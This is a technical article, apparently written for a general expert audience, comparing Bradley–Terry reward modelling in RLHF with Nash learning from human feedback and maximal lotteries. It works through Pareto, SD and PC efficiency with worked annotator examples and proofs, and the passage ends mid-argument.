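# Pareto efficiency in preference aggregation: maximal lotteries and Bradley–Terry reward models

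## From many annotators' comparisons to one model

Preference aggregation combines many people's preferences into one collective ranking or choice. Social choice theory, the field that studies it, has long treated Pareto efficiency as a minimal requirement, meaning that if everyone prefers one option to another, the collective result should not favor the second. Training a language model also requires preference aggregation, because developers tune the model on annotators' comparisons of its answers, and annotators often disagree.

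Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the established procedure, uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, to turn the comparisons into a numerical score for each answer. It then trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which Munos, Valko and colleagues proposed in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), drops the score and looks for a model whose answers are preferred at least half the time against those of any other model. In its ideal form, NLHF produces what voting theorists call a maximal lottery. Maximal lotteries are Pareto efficient in a strong sense, while a Bradley–Terry score can rank an answer below one that every annotator likes less. These two facts don't by themselves show that NLHF is better, because one concerns a lottery and the other a score. That difference accounts for much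 of the difficulty in comparing the two methods.

### One prompt and its annotators

The setting is a single prompt with a finite set of possible responses. An annotator is whoever or whatever compares the responses, usually a person but sometimes a written principle that an AI model applies. Each annotator ranks the responses without ties, and the list of these rankings is the *profile*. For example, someone asks a chatbot whether to lend money to a brother. Response *a* gives a plain recommendation, *b* sets out the considerations on both sides, and *c* replies with questions. Three annotators rank them as follows.

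| | Ana | Bob | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | a | c | b |
| 2nd | b | a | c |
| 3rd | c | b | a |

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, use the same pattern with colours as the responses.

The *margin* of one response over another is the share of annotators who prefer it minus the share who prefer the other. Ana and Bob prefer *a* to *b* and Carla does not, so the margin of *a* over *b* is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. The margin of *b* over *c* is also 1/3, and so is that of *c* over *a*. With rows and columns in the order *a*, *b*, *c*, the margins form the matrix

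$$M = \frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 0 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each annotator's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle. No response is a Condorcet winner, meaning one that a majority prefers to each of the others.

A *lottery* is a probability distribution over the responses. A language model's output for a prompt is one, since the model samples its answer. Maura-Rivero and colleagues take this as their starting point: training on comparisons maps a profile to a lottery, and so does a randomised voting rule. A *maximal lottery* is a lottery $p$ whose expected margin against every other lottery $q$ is at least zero:

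$$\sum_{y,\,y'} p(y)\,q(y')\,M(y,y') \;\ge\; 0 \quad\text{for all } q.$$

In the example the maximal lottery gives each response probability 1/3. Against any fixed rival its wins and losses then cancel, whereas a model that always answered *a* would lose to *c* by 1/3. Every profile has at least one maximal lottery, and exactly one if the number of annotators is odd, as Brandl and Brandt recount in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (2026). (They count annotators where the definition above takes shares, which only rescales the matrix.)

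Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, describe how annotation differs from voting. Voters typically rank a fixed list of candidates, whereas each annotator sees a few pairs from an unlimited supply of possible texts, and the result has to cover texts that nobody has compared. Theorists mostly set these differences aside at first and study what each procedure would do with complete information.

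### Fitting a reward

The Bradley–Terry model supposes that each response has a reward $r(y)$, and that an annotator prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability $\sigma(r(y) - r(y'))$. Here $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the logistic function, which turns any difference into a number between 0 and 1. Developers pool the comparisons of all annotators and choose the rewards that make the pooled data most likely. That amounts to minimising the loss

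$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\sum_{(y^+,\,y^-)} \log \sigma\big(r(y^+) - r(y^-)\big),$$

where the sum runs over all comparisons, $y^+$ is the response the annotator preferred and $y^-$ the other one.

When annotators split two to one on a pair, the loss for that pair is lowest when $\sigma$ of the gap equals 2/3, so the best gap is ln 2, about 0.69. (If they all agree, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so no finite gap is best.) Ana, Bob and Carla split two to one on all three pairs, so a perfect fit would need $r(a)-r(b)$, $r(b)-r(c)$ and $r(c)-r(a)$ all to equal ln 2. But these differences always add up to zero. If annotators compare every pair equally often, the best fit gives all three responses the same reward.

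A *free-score* reward model sets each response's reward separately, as in this example. Developers use *restricted* reward models, in which a neural network computes all rewards from shared parameters, so adjusting the reward of one response shifts the rewards of others. These shared parameters allow the model to score responses that no annotator has seen.

Once the reward is in place, developers train the language model against it. In the notation of Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, the aim is the output distribution $\pi$ that maximises

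$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[r(y)] \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}).$$

The second term, the KL penalty, grows as $\pi$ moves away from the distribution of a base model, and a larger $\beta$ makes it count for less. The exact solution is $\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}$, which weights each response's base probability by a factor that rises exponentially with its reward. A two-to-one split among annotators corresponds to a reward gap of $\ln 2$, which multiplies the odds between two responses by $2^\beta$, or 1,024 at $\beta = 10$. Halpern and colleagues therefore warn that a small error in the reward can become a large one in the output.

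With the money-lending prompt, the rewards are equal, so the trained model keeps the base model's distribution. Maura-Rivero and colleagues add that randomness in training would probably leave one response with a slightly higher reward. The model would then produce that response more often, although the annotators had given no reason for this.

### Training towards an equilibrium

Munos and colleagues replace the reward with a preference model. It takes two responses and returns $P(y \succ y')$, the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers $y$ to $y'$. Averaging over the responses that two language models would give yields $P(\pi \succ \pi')$, the probability that $\pi$ comes out ahead in a head-to-head comparison. The target is

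$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

This is a two-player game in which each player picks a model and one player's gain is the other's loss. At its Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by switching, and the equilibrium model scores at least one half against every opponent. Without ties, the margin of $y$ over $y'$ is $2P(y \succ y') - 1$, so a score of at least one half is equivalent to a margin of at least zero. The equilibrium is therefore a maximal lottery when there is one prompt, a finite set of responses and no KL penalty, as Maura-Rivero and colleagues proved.

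In training, the current model produces one response and an opponent produces another. In the main algorithm, the opponent is a blend of the current model and the base model. The preference model's estimate for the pair is the reward for an ordinary reinforcement-learning step. Developers add a KL penalty here too, one for each player. According to *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026), the penalty gives the game enough curvature to leave exactly one equilibrium. That equilibrium is a compromise between the maximal lottery and the base model, so theorems about maximal lotteries may not apply to the trained model.

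Munos and colleagues illustrate the contrast with a population of three types of people. Each type has one firm preference and is indifferent otherwise, and together the three preferences form a cycle. If one type is slightly rarer than the others, the reward-based route without a penalty gives all probability to a single response, and a small shift the other way moves it all to a different one. The equilibrium stays close to one third for each response throughout. The two approaches also differ in how they depend on the data. With unlimited comparisons, $P(y \succ y')$ is the share of people who prefer $y$, whichever pairs the developers chose to show. The best-fitting reward depends on that choice, because it measures each response against the particular mix of responses it was compared with.

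### Estimating a truth or weighing values

Maximum likelihood has a clear justification when all annotators are trying to judge the same thing. Each comparison is then a noisy measurement of one true quality, and pooling many comparisons averages out the noise. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, treat Bradley–Terry fitting as an example of this approach and argue that it loses this justification when people differ because they hold different values. Ana may want a straight answer and Carla a balanced one, and neither is wrong. The reward then has no true quality to approximate, and the loss function determines which preferences it favours.

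It is hard to say how much real disagreement is of this sort. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reported that its comparisons had no unambiguous right answer and that annotators with a similar understanding of the task disagreed significantly. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), two annotators agreed on 72% of comparisons between summaries. Taking the most common label from three annotators raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

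Those figures fit quite well with the disagreement being pure error. If everyone, researchers included, independently picks the truly better summary 83% of the time, then two people agree 72% of the time, and one person agrees with the majority of three others 78% of the time. But the same rates result if nobody errs and a random 17% of people hold a minority view on each pair. Agreement rates therefore can't distinguish error from real differences in preference, and neither can a pool of comparisons that doesn't record who made each one. The summarisation researchers agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed with each other, against 65% to 80% otherwise, so a good part of the disagreement about summaries was probably error or ambiguity that conversation could clear up. There is less reason to expect that for prompts about abortion or about lending money to a brother.

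Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects the comparisons but is missing from the data, including who judged and by what criteria. They proved that standard preference learning aggregates over it by the Borda count, a voting rule that scores a response by how often annotators prefer it to a random alternative. NLHF aggregates by a different rule. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) treats both methods as having counterparts in social choice. Dai and Fleisig point out that preference modelling involves both generalising to new outputs and deciding how to combine people's preferences, and that RLHF researchers had worked almost exclusively on generalising.

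### Three meanings of "Pareto"

Pareto efficiency is an obvious test for a rule that combines preferences, since it applies only where nobody disagrees. However, the literature uses the term for three different properties.

In Ge and colleagues' definition, an aggregate ranking satisfies *Pareto optimality*, or unanimity, if it ranks $y$ above $y'$ whenever every annotator prefers $y$ to $y'$. For a reward model, this means $r(y) > r(y')$. Suppose the chatbot has another response *d*, a rambling version of *a*, and Ana, Bob and Carla all rank it directly below *a*. A reward model that scores *d* above *a* violates Pareto optimality.

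A lottery is *ex post efficient* if it gives zero probability to every response that has an alternative all annotators prefer. A language model that gives such a response, *d*, one time in a thousand is not ex post efficient, even if the rest of its output is sensible.

*SD-efficiency* is also a property of a lottery, but a more demanding one. It requires that no other lottery be at least as good for every annotator and better for at least one. Stochastic dominance (SD) is a cautious way to compare lotteries when only an annotator's ranking of single responses is known. One lottery dominates another for an annotator if, for every response, it is at least as likely to yield something at least that good. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (Brandl, Brandt and Suksompong, 2015) gives an example that fits Ana, who ranks *a* over *b* over *c*. A lottery with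 2/3 on *a* and 1/3 on *c* dominates the even lottery over all three. The first lottery has the higher expected utility for any utilities that respect Ana's ranking. Stochastic dominance cannot rank the first lottery against one that always yields *b*, because Ana's preference between them depends on how much she likes *b*.

Under pairwise comparison (PC), an annotator compares two lotteries by drawing one response from each and prefers the lottery that more often gives the better response. Ana therefore prefers the lottery to *b*, since it yields *a* with probability 2/3. PC ranks every pair of lotteries that SD ranks and some that SD does not, so more lotteries can count as improvements on a given one. Brandt, Lederer and Suksompong (2022), in *Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences*, state that PC-efficiency implies SD-efficiency, which implies ex post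 efficiency.

Echenique, Root and Sandomirskiy (2022), in *Efficiency in Random Resource Allocation and Social Choice*, show the difference between ex post efficiency and SD-efficiency with a profile that adds three responses, *x*, *y* and *z*, to the one above.

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | a | x | b | y | c | z |
| Bob | c | y | a | z | b | x |
| Carla | b | z | c | x | a | y |

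The annotators disagree about every pair of responses, so none of the six is unanimously preferred to another, and any lottery over them is ex post efficient. The even lottery over *x*, *y* and *z* gives each annotator an equal chance of their second, fourth or sixth choice. The even lottery over *a*, *b* and *c* gives each an equal chance of their first, third or fifth choice, so all three annotators prefer it.

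Pareto optimality is a property of a reward model, whereas ex post efficiency and SD-efficiency are properties of a distribution over outputs, and neither kind of property implies the other. A reward model can order every unanimous pair correctly, including *a* above *d*, and the language model trained on it will still sometimes answer *d*, because the formula for $\pi^*$ leaves a positive probability on every response that the base model might give. The KL-penalised version of NLHF does the same. Conversely, a reward model may reverse a unanimous pair far down its ranking but still put first a response to which the annotators do not unanimously prefer any other. Without a penalty, training would put all probability on that top response, and no other lottery stochastically dominates this outcome for all annotators. A maximal lottery does not rank the responses, so if *a* and *d* both have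 probability zero, it places neither above the other.

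## The case for maximal lotteries: no other lottery is better for everyone

The strongest argument for maximal lotteries is a theorem whose proof takes only a few lines of algebra. Researchers reached it in stages. *Probabilistic Social Choice Based on Simple Voting Comparisons* (Fishburn, 1984) showed that a maximal lottery never selects a response when another is better for everyone. *On the Tradeoff between Economic Efficiency and Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice* (Aziz, Brandt and Brill, 2013) extended this to SD-efficiency, and *On the tradeoff between efficiency and strategyproofness* (Aziz, Brandl and colleagues, 2018) extended it to PC-efficiency.

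### Working out a maximal lottery

If a lottery is written as a column of probabilities, the definition of a maximal lottery $p$ becomes

$$p^{\mathsf T} M q \;\ge\; 0 \quad\text{for all lotteries } q,$$

where $M$ is the margin matrix. It is enough to check rivals that always give the same response, because the expected margin against a mixture is an average of the margins against its parts. A lottery is therefore maximal exactly when the row $p^{\mathsf T}M$ has no negative entry.

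Ana, Bob and Carla's cycle had equal margins, so its maximal lottery was even. Brandt (2017), in *Rolling the Dice*, works through a lopsided cycle with five annotators. Two of them rank *a* over *b* over *c*, two rank *b* over *c* over *a*, and one ranks *c* over *a* over *b*. Response *a* beats *b* by three to two, *b* beats *c* by four to one, and *c* beats *a* by three to two:

$$M = \frac{1}{5}\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 0 & 3 \\ 1 & -3 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

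The lottery needs $p_c \ge p_b$ to avoid losing to *a*, $p_a \ge 3p_c$ to avoid losing to *b*, and $3p_b \ge p_a$ to avoid losing to *c*. Together these give $p_a \ge 3p_c \ge 3p_b \ge p_a$, so all three hold with equality and the only maximal lottery puts 3/5 on *a* and 1/5 each on *b* and *c*. *a* gets the most probability even though the largest majority prefers *b* to *c*, because *b* loses narrowly to *a* and wins heavily against *c*, and so would beat any lottery in which *a* was less than three times as likely as *c*.

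John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that such a lottery always exists. The matrix describes a game that is the same for both players, so neither has an advantage, and the theorem gives each a strategy that at least breaks even on average. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015) note in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* that linear programming, a standard optimisation method, finds the lottery efficiently. If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery gives it all the probability. In simulations that Brandl, Brandt and Seedig cite, with 15 voters and a model of preferences common in political science, a Condorcet winner existed 98% of the time with three alternatives and 59% of the time with fifty.

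A lottery could break even against every other lottery by pleasing a majority and leaving everyone else worse off. Efficiency concerns each annotator separately, so the proof has to start from how one annotator compares two lotteries.

### How one annotator compares two lotteries

Suppose an annotator ranks the responses $y_1, y_2, \dots, y_m$ from best to worst. Let $F_k(q)$ be the probability that lottery $q$ yields one of the annotator's top $k$ responses. Lottery $q$ stochastically dominates $p$ if $F_k(q) \ge F_k(p)$ for every $k$, and the dominance is strict if at least one of these inequalities is strict. If $u$ is a utility function that fits the ranking, the expected utility of $q$ is

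$$u(y_m) + \sum_{k=1}^{m-1} \big(u(y_k) - u(y_{k+1})\big)\,F_k(q).$$

Every gap $u(y_k) - u(y_{k+1})$ is positive. If, for every $k$, $q$ puts at least as much total probability on $y_1, \dots, y_k$ as $p$ does, then $q$ has at least as much expected utility as $p$, whatever the sizes of the gaps. If $q$ puts less there for some $k$, then $p$ has more expected utility under a utility function whose gap at that $k$ is sufficiently larger than the others. So $q$ stochastically dominates $p$ exactly when it has at least as much expected utility under every utility function that fits the ranking.

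Often they do not agree. Take an annotator who ranks *a* over *b* over *c*, and two lotteries from Brandl, Brandt and Stricker (2018), in *An Analytical and Experimental Comparison of Maximal Lottery Schemes*:

| | a | b | c | Chance of the top response | Chance of one of the top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| p | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |

Neither lottery dominates the other, but an annotator who judges by PC prefers $q$. Lottery $q$ gives the better response whenever it yields *a*, which happens half the time. Lottery $p$ gives the better one when it yields *b* and $q$ yields *c*, which has probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. In the remaining sixth of cases, both yield *c*. If the two lotteries are the outputs of two language models, this comparison is the win rate that this annotator would report.

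That makes PC natural for data made of head-to-head choices, but it ignores how much better one response is than another. It can also make an annotator's preferences between lotteries inconsistent. Brandt and colleagues describe an annotator who ranks *a* over *b* over *c* over *d*. Under PC, the annotator is indifferent between getting *b* for certain and an even chance of *a* or *d*, and also between that gamble and an even chance of *b* or *c*. But the annotator strictly prefers getting *b* for certain to an even chance of *b* or *c*. Someone who doubts PC can still accept SD-efficiency, which follows from PC-efficiency and assumes only that annotators maximise some expected utility.

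### The proof

For annotator $i$, let $\varphi_i(y, y')$ be 1 if the annotator prefers $y$, −1 if the annotator prefers $y'$, and 0 if the two are the same response. For lotteries, define

$$\varphi_i(q,p) = \sum_{y,\,y'} q(y)\,p(y')\,\varphi_i(y,y').$$

This is the probability that $q$ gives annotator $i$ the better response minus the probability that $p$ does. By PC, the annotator prefers $q$ if the number is positive and is indifferent if it is zero. The average of $\varphi_i(y,y')$ over all $n$ annotators is the share who prefer $y$ minus the share who prefer $y'$, which is the margin. Hence

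$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \varphi_i(q,p) \;=\; q^{\mathsf T} M p.$$

Suppose that $p$ is a maximal lottery and that some lottery $q$ is at least as good as $p$ for every annotator by PC and better for at least one. Then no term in the sum is negative and at least one is positive, so $q^{\mathsf T}Mp > 0$. Reversing a comparison changes the sign of its margin, so $p^{\mathsf T}Mq < 0$. But a maximal lottery has an expected margin of at least zero against every lottery, so no such $q$ exists and $p$ is PC-efficient.

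To get SD-efficiency, it remains to show that an annotator who prefers $q$ by stochastic dominance also prefers it by PC. Write $d_k = F_k(q) - F_k(p)$ for the lead that $q$ has over $p$ among the annotator's top $k$ responses, with $d_0 = d_m = 0$. Compared with a fresh draw from $p$, a draw from $q$ is more likely by $d_{k-1}$ to be better than $y_k$ and less likely by $d_k$ to be worse. Two draws from $p$ are evenly matched, so $\varphi_i(p,p) = 0$, and subtracting it gives

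$$\varphi_i(q,p) = \varphi_i(q,p) - \varphi_i(p,p) = \sum_{k=1}^{m} p(y_k)\,\big(d_{k-1} + d_k\big).$$

Under stochastic dominance no lead is negative, so the sum is at least zero. Aziz, Brandt and Brill prove this in a lemma. The contradiction also needs a strict version, which Brandt and colleagues state.

The strict version follows from the same formula. If the dominance is strict, $q$ has a positive lead somewhere in the ranking. The lead must return to zero by the bottom, where both cumulative probabilities equal 1. Let $y_k$ be the response at which it falls to zero. Then $p$ gives $y_k$ more probability than $q$ does, so $p(y_k)$ is positive. Since $d_{k-1}$ is also positive, the sum contains a positive term. A lottery that SD-dominates $p$ for the whole group would therefore also PC-dominate it, which is impossible if $p$ is a maximal lottery.

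In the six-response profile of Echenique and colleagues, let $q$ be the even lottery over *a*, *b* and *c*, and let $p$ be the even lottery over *x*, *y* and *z*. Then $\varphi_i(q,p)$ is 1/3 for every annotator, so $p$ loses to $q$ by an expected margin of 1/3 and cannot be maximal. The same averaging works for any profile, because if a change of lottery benefits some annotators and harms none, the new lottery beats the old one by a positive expected margin.

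The PC part of the proof does not assume that annotators have consistent rankings. An annotator who prefers *a* to *b*, *b* to *c* and *c* to *a* still has a value of $\varphi_i$ for every pair, and the average still equals the margin. This helps with annotation because people see isolated pairs and may well contradict themselves.

Ex post efficiency follows from SD-efficiency. If a lottery gives some probability to *d*, the rambling version of *a*, moving that probability to *a* improves the lottery for all three annotators, so a maximal lottery can't give *d* any. Some alignment research uses "Pareto efficiency" for a weaker condition. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) defines it as the trained model giving a unanimously preferred response at least as much probability as the response it beats. A model that answered *a* and *d* equally often would meet this condition, although every annotator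 would rather it never answered *d*.

### A loss that no single response causes

Random dictatorship is the obvious alternative way to randomise fairly. It picks an annotator at random and gives that annotator's favourite response. When annotators can rank responses equally, the usual extension is random serial dictatorship, in which annotators take turns in random order and each keeps only their favourites among the remaining responses. This procedure is ex post efficient, meaning that it never ends on a response that everyone would trade for another.

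Stricker's *An Asymptotic Study of the Axiomatic Properties of Social Decision Schemes* gives an example in which it is still inefficient. Four people choose among four snacks, and each person has two equal favourites.

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best (tied) | apple, cherries | apple, doughnut | banana, cherries | banana, doughnut |
| Middle | banana | banana | apple | apple |
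| Worst | doughnut | cherries | doughnut | cherries |

If person 1 goes first, the apple and cherries remain. Person 3 would then choose cherries, while person 2 or person 4 would choose the apple. So when person 1 goes first, the outcome is the apple with probability 2/3 and cherries with probability 1/3. Repeating this for each of the other people going first gives overall probabilities of 1/3 for apple, 1/3 for banana, 1/6 for cherries and 1/6 for doughnut.

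All four people prefer an even chance of apple or banana to the serial dictatorship lottery. Person 1 gets a favourite half the time under either lottery, but gets the doughnut, their worst option, one time in six under serial dictatorship and never under the even lottery. The others gain in the same way. Cherries are a favourite for persons 1 and 3 and the worst option for persons 2 and 4, and the doughnut is the reverse. A lottery between those two therefore gives everyone either a favourite or their worst option, whereas a lottery between apple and banana gives everyone either a favourite or their middle option.

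No snack here is unanimously worse than another. Aziz, Brandl and Brandt (2015), in *Universal Pareto dominance and welfare for plausible utility functions*, found that SD-efficiency depends only on which responses have positive probability, and that mixing two SD-efficient lotteries can produce an inefficient one. Always serving cherries and always serving doughnuts are both SD-efficient, but alternating between them is not. A filter that removes unanimously bad answers from a model's output one at a time would not catch this inefficiency.

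Apple and banana tie with each other, and each beats both cherries and doughnut by a margin of 1/4. The lottery from serial dictatorship gives cherries and doughnut a total probability of 1/3, so it loses to the even lottery over apple and banana by 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. With an even number of people there can be several maximal lotteries, and here every lottery over apple and banana is one.

Random serial dictatorship is rarely SD-inefficient. Aziz, Brandt and Brill report that it is always SD-efficient with three or fewer alternatives. In Stricker's simulations, with up to 11 voters and between four and nine alternatives, it was inefficient in fewer than 1% of profiles. When no voter ranks any alternatives as tied, random dictatorship is always SD-efficient.

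Random dictatorship can still fail PC-efficiency. Suppose one annotator ranks *a* over *b* over *c*, another ranks them in the opposite order, and a third puts *b* first. Random dictatorship gives each response probability 1/3. By PC, always answering *b* is better for the third annotator and just as good for the first two, who are as likely to gain from the change as to lose. The maximal lottery always gives *b*, since *b* is the Condorcet winner. This comparison depends on PC, which ignores how strongly annotators prefer one response to another. If the first two annotators care intensely about getting their favourite and hardly at all about the difference between second and last, they are better off with the random draw.

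For any SD-inefficient lottery, there is always an SD-efficient one that everyone accepts as an improvement, and Aziz, Brandl and Brandt show how to compute it. The same is not always true for PC-efficiency. Brandt and colleagues constructed a profile with five responses and eight annotators in which every sequence of PC-improvements from a certain lottery leads back to that lottery. A group can therefore be unable to reach a PC-efficient lottery through steps that nobody objects to, even though a maximal lottery is easy to compute directly.

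### Efficiency as total utility

A lottery is SD-efficient if and only if it maximises total expected utility for some set of utility functions, one for each annotator and each fitting that annotator's ranking. Aziz, Brandl and Brandt trace this result to Andrew McLennan, who proved it in 2002 for the random assignment of objects to people. Gabriel Carroll extended it to social choice in general in 2010, and Aziz, Brandl and Brandt extended it further to PC and other preferences that do not fit expected utility.

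If $p$ maximises the total for some choice of fitting utilities, it is SD-efficient, because any lottery that stochastically dominated it for the group would have a higher total under every such choice. The converse is harder to prove, because SD-efficiency directly implies only that for each rival lottery there are some utilities under which the rival is no improvement, and these utilities may differ between rivals. Carroll used a geometric lemma about separating convex sets to show that there is a single choice of utilities under which no rival is an improvement.

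In the snack example, each person's utilities for apple and banana add up to more than their utilities for cherries and doughnut, because best plus middle exceeds best plus worst. A lottery that maximises total utility can mix only options with equal totals, so a lottery over all four snacks cannot maximise it under any utilities that fit the preferences. The theorem therefore correctly classes the result of serial dictatorship as inefficient.

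If Ana, Bob and Carla each assign utilities of 2, 1 and 0 to their first, second and third choices, every response has a total utility of 3. The even lottery maximises that total, but so does any single response, so a utilitarian who knew these utilities would have no reason to randomise. The theorem shows that a maximal lottery is not wasteful under at least one set of utilities consistent with the rankings. This is much weaker than showing that it maximises the annotators' actual welfare, which the rankings alone cannot establish because they don't record whose preferences are stronger.

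### Why the size of a majority matters

Some versions of maximal lotteries use only the direction of each majority, replacing every positive margin with 1 and every negative margin with −1 before solving the game. Germain Kreweras, who first considered maximal lotteries in 1965, did this, and so did several later authors. Fishburn allowed a family of such transformations. In the five-annotator cycle above, the unweighted version gives each response probability 1/3, whereas the weighted version gives 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. Cubing the margins would raise the probability of *a* to 27/29.

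Brandl, Brandt and Stricker proved that lotteries based on the untransformed margins are always PC-efficient, while every other version in Fishburn's family violates even SD-efficiency for some numbers of annotators and responses. The proof above does not extend to those versions because it relies on the margin being exactly the average of the annotators' individual comparisons, which a transformed margin no longer is.

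They illustrate the failure of the unweighted version with five annotators and nine responses.

| Annotator | Ranking from best to worst |
|---|---|
| 1 | a, **d, i**, b, **e, g**, c, **f, h** |
| 2 | b, **f, i**, c, **d, g**, a, **e, h** |
| 3 | **e, h**, c, **d, g**, b, **f, i**, a |
| 4 | **e, g**, c, **f, h**, a, **d, i**, b |
| 5 | **f, h**, a, **d, i**, b, **e, g**, c |

Each response beats four others by majority, and the pattern of wins is so symmetrical that the unweighted version gives all nine the same probability, 1/9. But in every ranking, each of *d*, *e* and *f* is immediately above one of *g*, *h* and *i*, as the bold pairs show. Moving all the probability of *g*, *h* and *i* to *d*, *e* and *f* therefore makes the lottery better for all five annotators.

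The improved lottery beats the even one by 2/27 with the weighted margins, but the two draw when only wins and losses count. Responses *d*, *e* and *f* win six of their nine comparisons with *g*, *h* and *i* by four to one and lose the other three by three to two. Against *a*, *b* and *c*, the two groups have the same total margin, but that of *g*, *h* and *i* comes from many narrow wins, while that of *d*, *e* and *f* comes from a few large ones. Counting every win as 1 overstates the narrow wins just enough that the lotteries draw, even though the improvement is unanimous. Brandl, Brandt and Stricker show that no rule that treats responses symmetrically and uses only the direction of majorities can be SD-efficient once there are nine responses.

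The efficiency guarantee applies to NLHF because the game that Munos and colleagues set up uses the probability that an annotator prefers one response to another. The method therefore requires a good estimate of that probability. If developers collected several votes on each pair but trained the preference model only on the majority labels, they would be aiming at the unweighted lottery and would lose that guarantee.

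### What efficiency leaves open

Always giving Ana her favourite response is also efficient, whatever Bob and Carla prefer. Any other lottery would sometimes give her something worse, so she would object to any change, whether annotators judge by SD or by PC. Aziz (2015), in *Characterizing SW-Efficiency in the Social Choice Domain*, makes the point in terms of utility. If the annotators do not unanimously prefer some other response to a given one, that response can have the highest total utility. This happens when each annotator likes it much more than the responses they rank below it and only slightly less than those they rank above it.

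Aziz, Brandl and Brandt showed that a lottery is PC-efficient exactly when some choice of positive weights for the annotators makes it a maximal lottery. For instance, if Ana has more than half of the total weight, her favourite becomes the Condorcet winner. If a few annotators supply most of the comparisons, the equilibrium will lean towards their preferences, but it can still be PC-efficient provided that each annotator's share of the data is the same for every pair. Efficiency gives no reason to weight annotators equally, which is a separate decision about fairness.

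SD-efficiency is not unique to maximal lotteries either. Brandt lists the rule that picks the response with the highest Borda score as SD-efficient, though not PC-efficient. (Borda scores amount to total utility with equal gaps between places in each ranking, so this follows from the welfare theorem.) What distinguishes maximal lotteries is a combination of consistency requirements. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig proved that, under mild technical conditions, no other rule satisfies both of the following:

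- If two separate groups of annotators would each choose a certain lottery, the combined group chooses it too.
- If annotators all rank several variants of a response next to each other, adding the variants leaves the probabilities of the other responses unchanged, and the variants divide the original's probability as they would if they were the only options.

The requirement about variants suits language models because they can phrase the same answer in many ways. If the chatbot had ten paraphrases of *a*, the maximal lottery for Ana, Bob and Carla would still give *b* and *c* one third each.

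Under maximal lotteries, an annotator can sometimes gain by misreporting preferences. Suppose that one of the two annotators who ranked *a* over *b* over *c* in the five-annotator cycle really prefers *c* to *b*. With honest answers, all three majorities would be three to two, and each response would get 1/3. By misreporting the order of *b* and *c*, this annotator raises the probability of *a* to 3/5 and the combined probability of *a* and *c* from 2/3 to 4/5, which is better under stochastic dominance. Aziz, Brandt and Brill give this example. Aziz, Brandl and colleagues proved that every PC-efficient rule that treats annotators and responses symmetrically allows some profitable misreport, as judged by PC. Brandt and colleagues proved the same for rankings without ties when there are at least four responses. Brandl, Brandt and Stricker showed that with maximal lotteries, no single annotator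 can gain by lying when there is a Condorcet winner.

Finally, the guarantee covers only the people whose preferences are in the profile. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026), which applies maximal lotteries to whole language models instead of responses, gives an example with three models and two groups of users. Among English speakers, one model beats both others, so the maximal lottery always picks it. Among Spanish speakers, the three models form a cycle, so the lottery randomizes among them. For the combined population, the lottery can shift with the proportions of the two groups even when a majority still prefers the same model in each pair. A lottery that is efficient for the annotators may therefore be one that every user outside the annotator pool would want to change.

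## The case against Bradley–Terry: a preference shared by everyone can be reversed

Maximal lotteries are efficient because they average the annotators' comparisons. Bradley–Terry fitting also adds up those comparisons, but Ge and colleagues proved that when the reward model is restricted, the best-fitting reward can place a response above one that every annotator prefers. This can happen even with complete data, equal numbers of comparisons for every pair and a reward model that could have ranked the pair correctly.

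### Linear rewards and linear annotators

The proof uses *linear* reward models. Each response $y$ has a feature vector $x_y$, a list of $d$ numbers that describe it, and its reward is a weighted sum of those numbers:

$$r_\theta(y) = \langle \theta, x_y \rangle = \theta_1 x_{y,1} + \dots + \theta_d x_{y,d}.$$

Training can change only the weights $\theta$. Developers can build such a model by removing the last layer of a pretrained language model, treating the numbers it then produces (the embedding) as fixed features, and training a single linear layer on top. Halpern and colleagues point out that in many settings the embedding is also trained, and they regard the linear model as a convenient special case.

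The annotators' preferences are linear too. Each annotator has a private weight vector $v$ and prefers $y$ to $y'$ when $\langle v, x_y - x_{y'} \rangle > 0$, so the preference depends only on the direction of $x_y - x_{y'}$. Developers see the ranking that $v$ produces but never learn $v$ itself.

This assumption favors the reward model, because in general a linear reward cannot express every ranking. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) gives the example of three responses with a single feature, equal to 0, 1 and 2. Any linear reward ranks them in increasing or decreasing order, so the middle one never comes first. But if every annotator's ranking comes from a weight vector, then any one annotator's vector gives a linear reward that ranks all unanimous pairs correctly. So when the fitted reward reverses a unanimous pair, another linear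 reward would have avoided the error.

Ge and colleagues consider any method that chooses $\theta$ to minimise a total loss of the form

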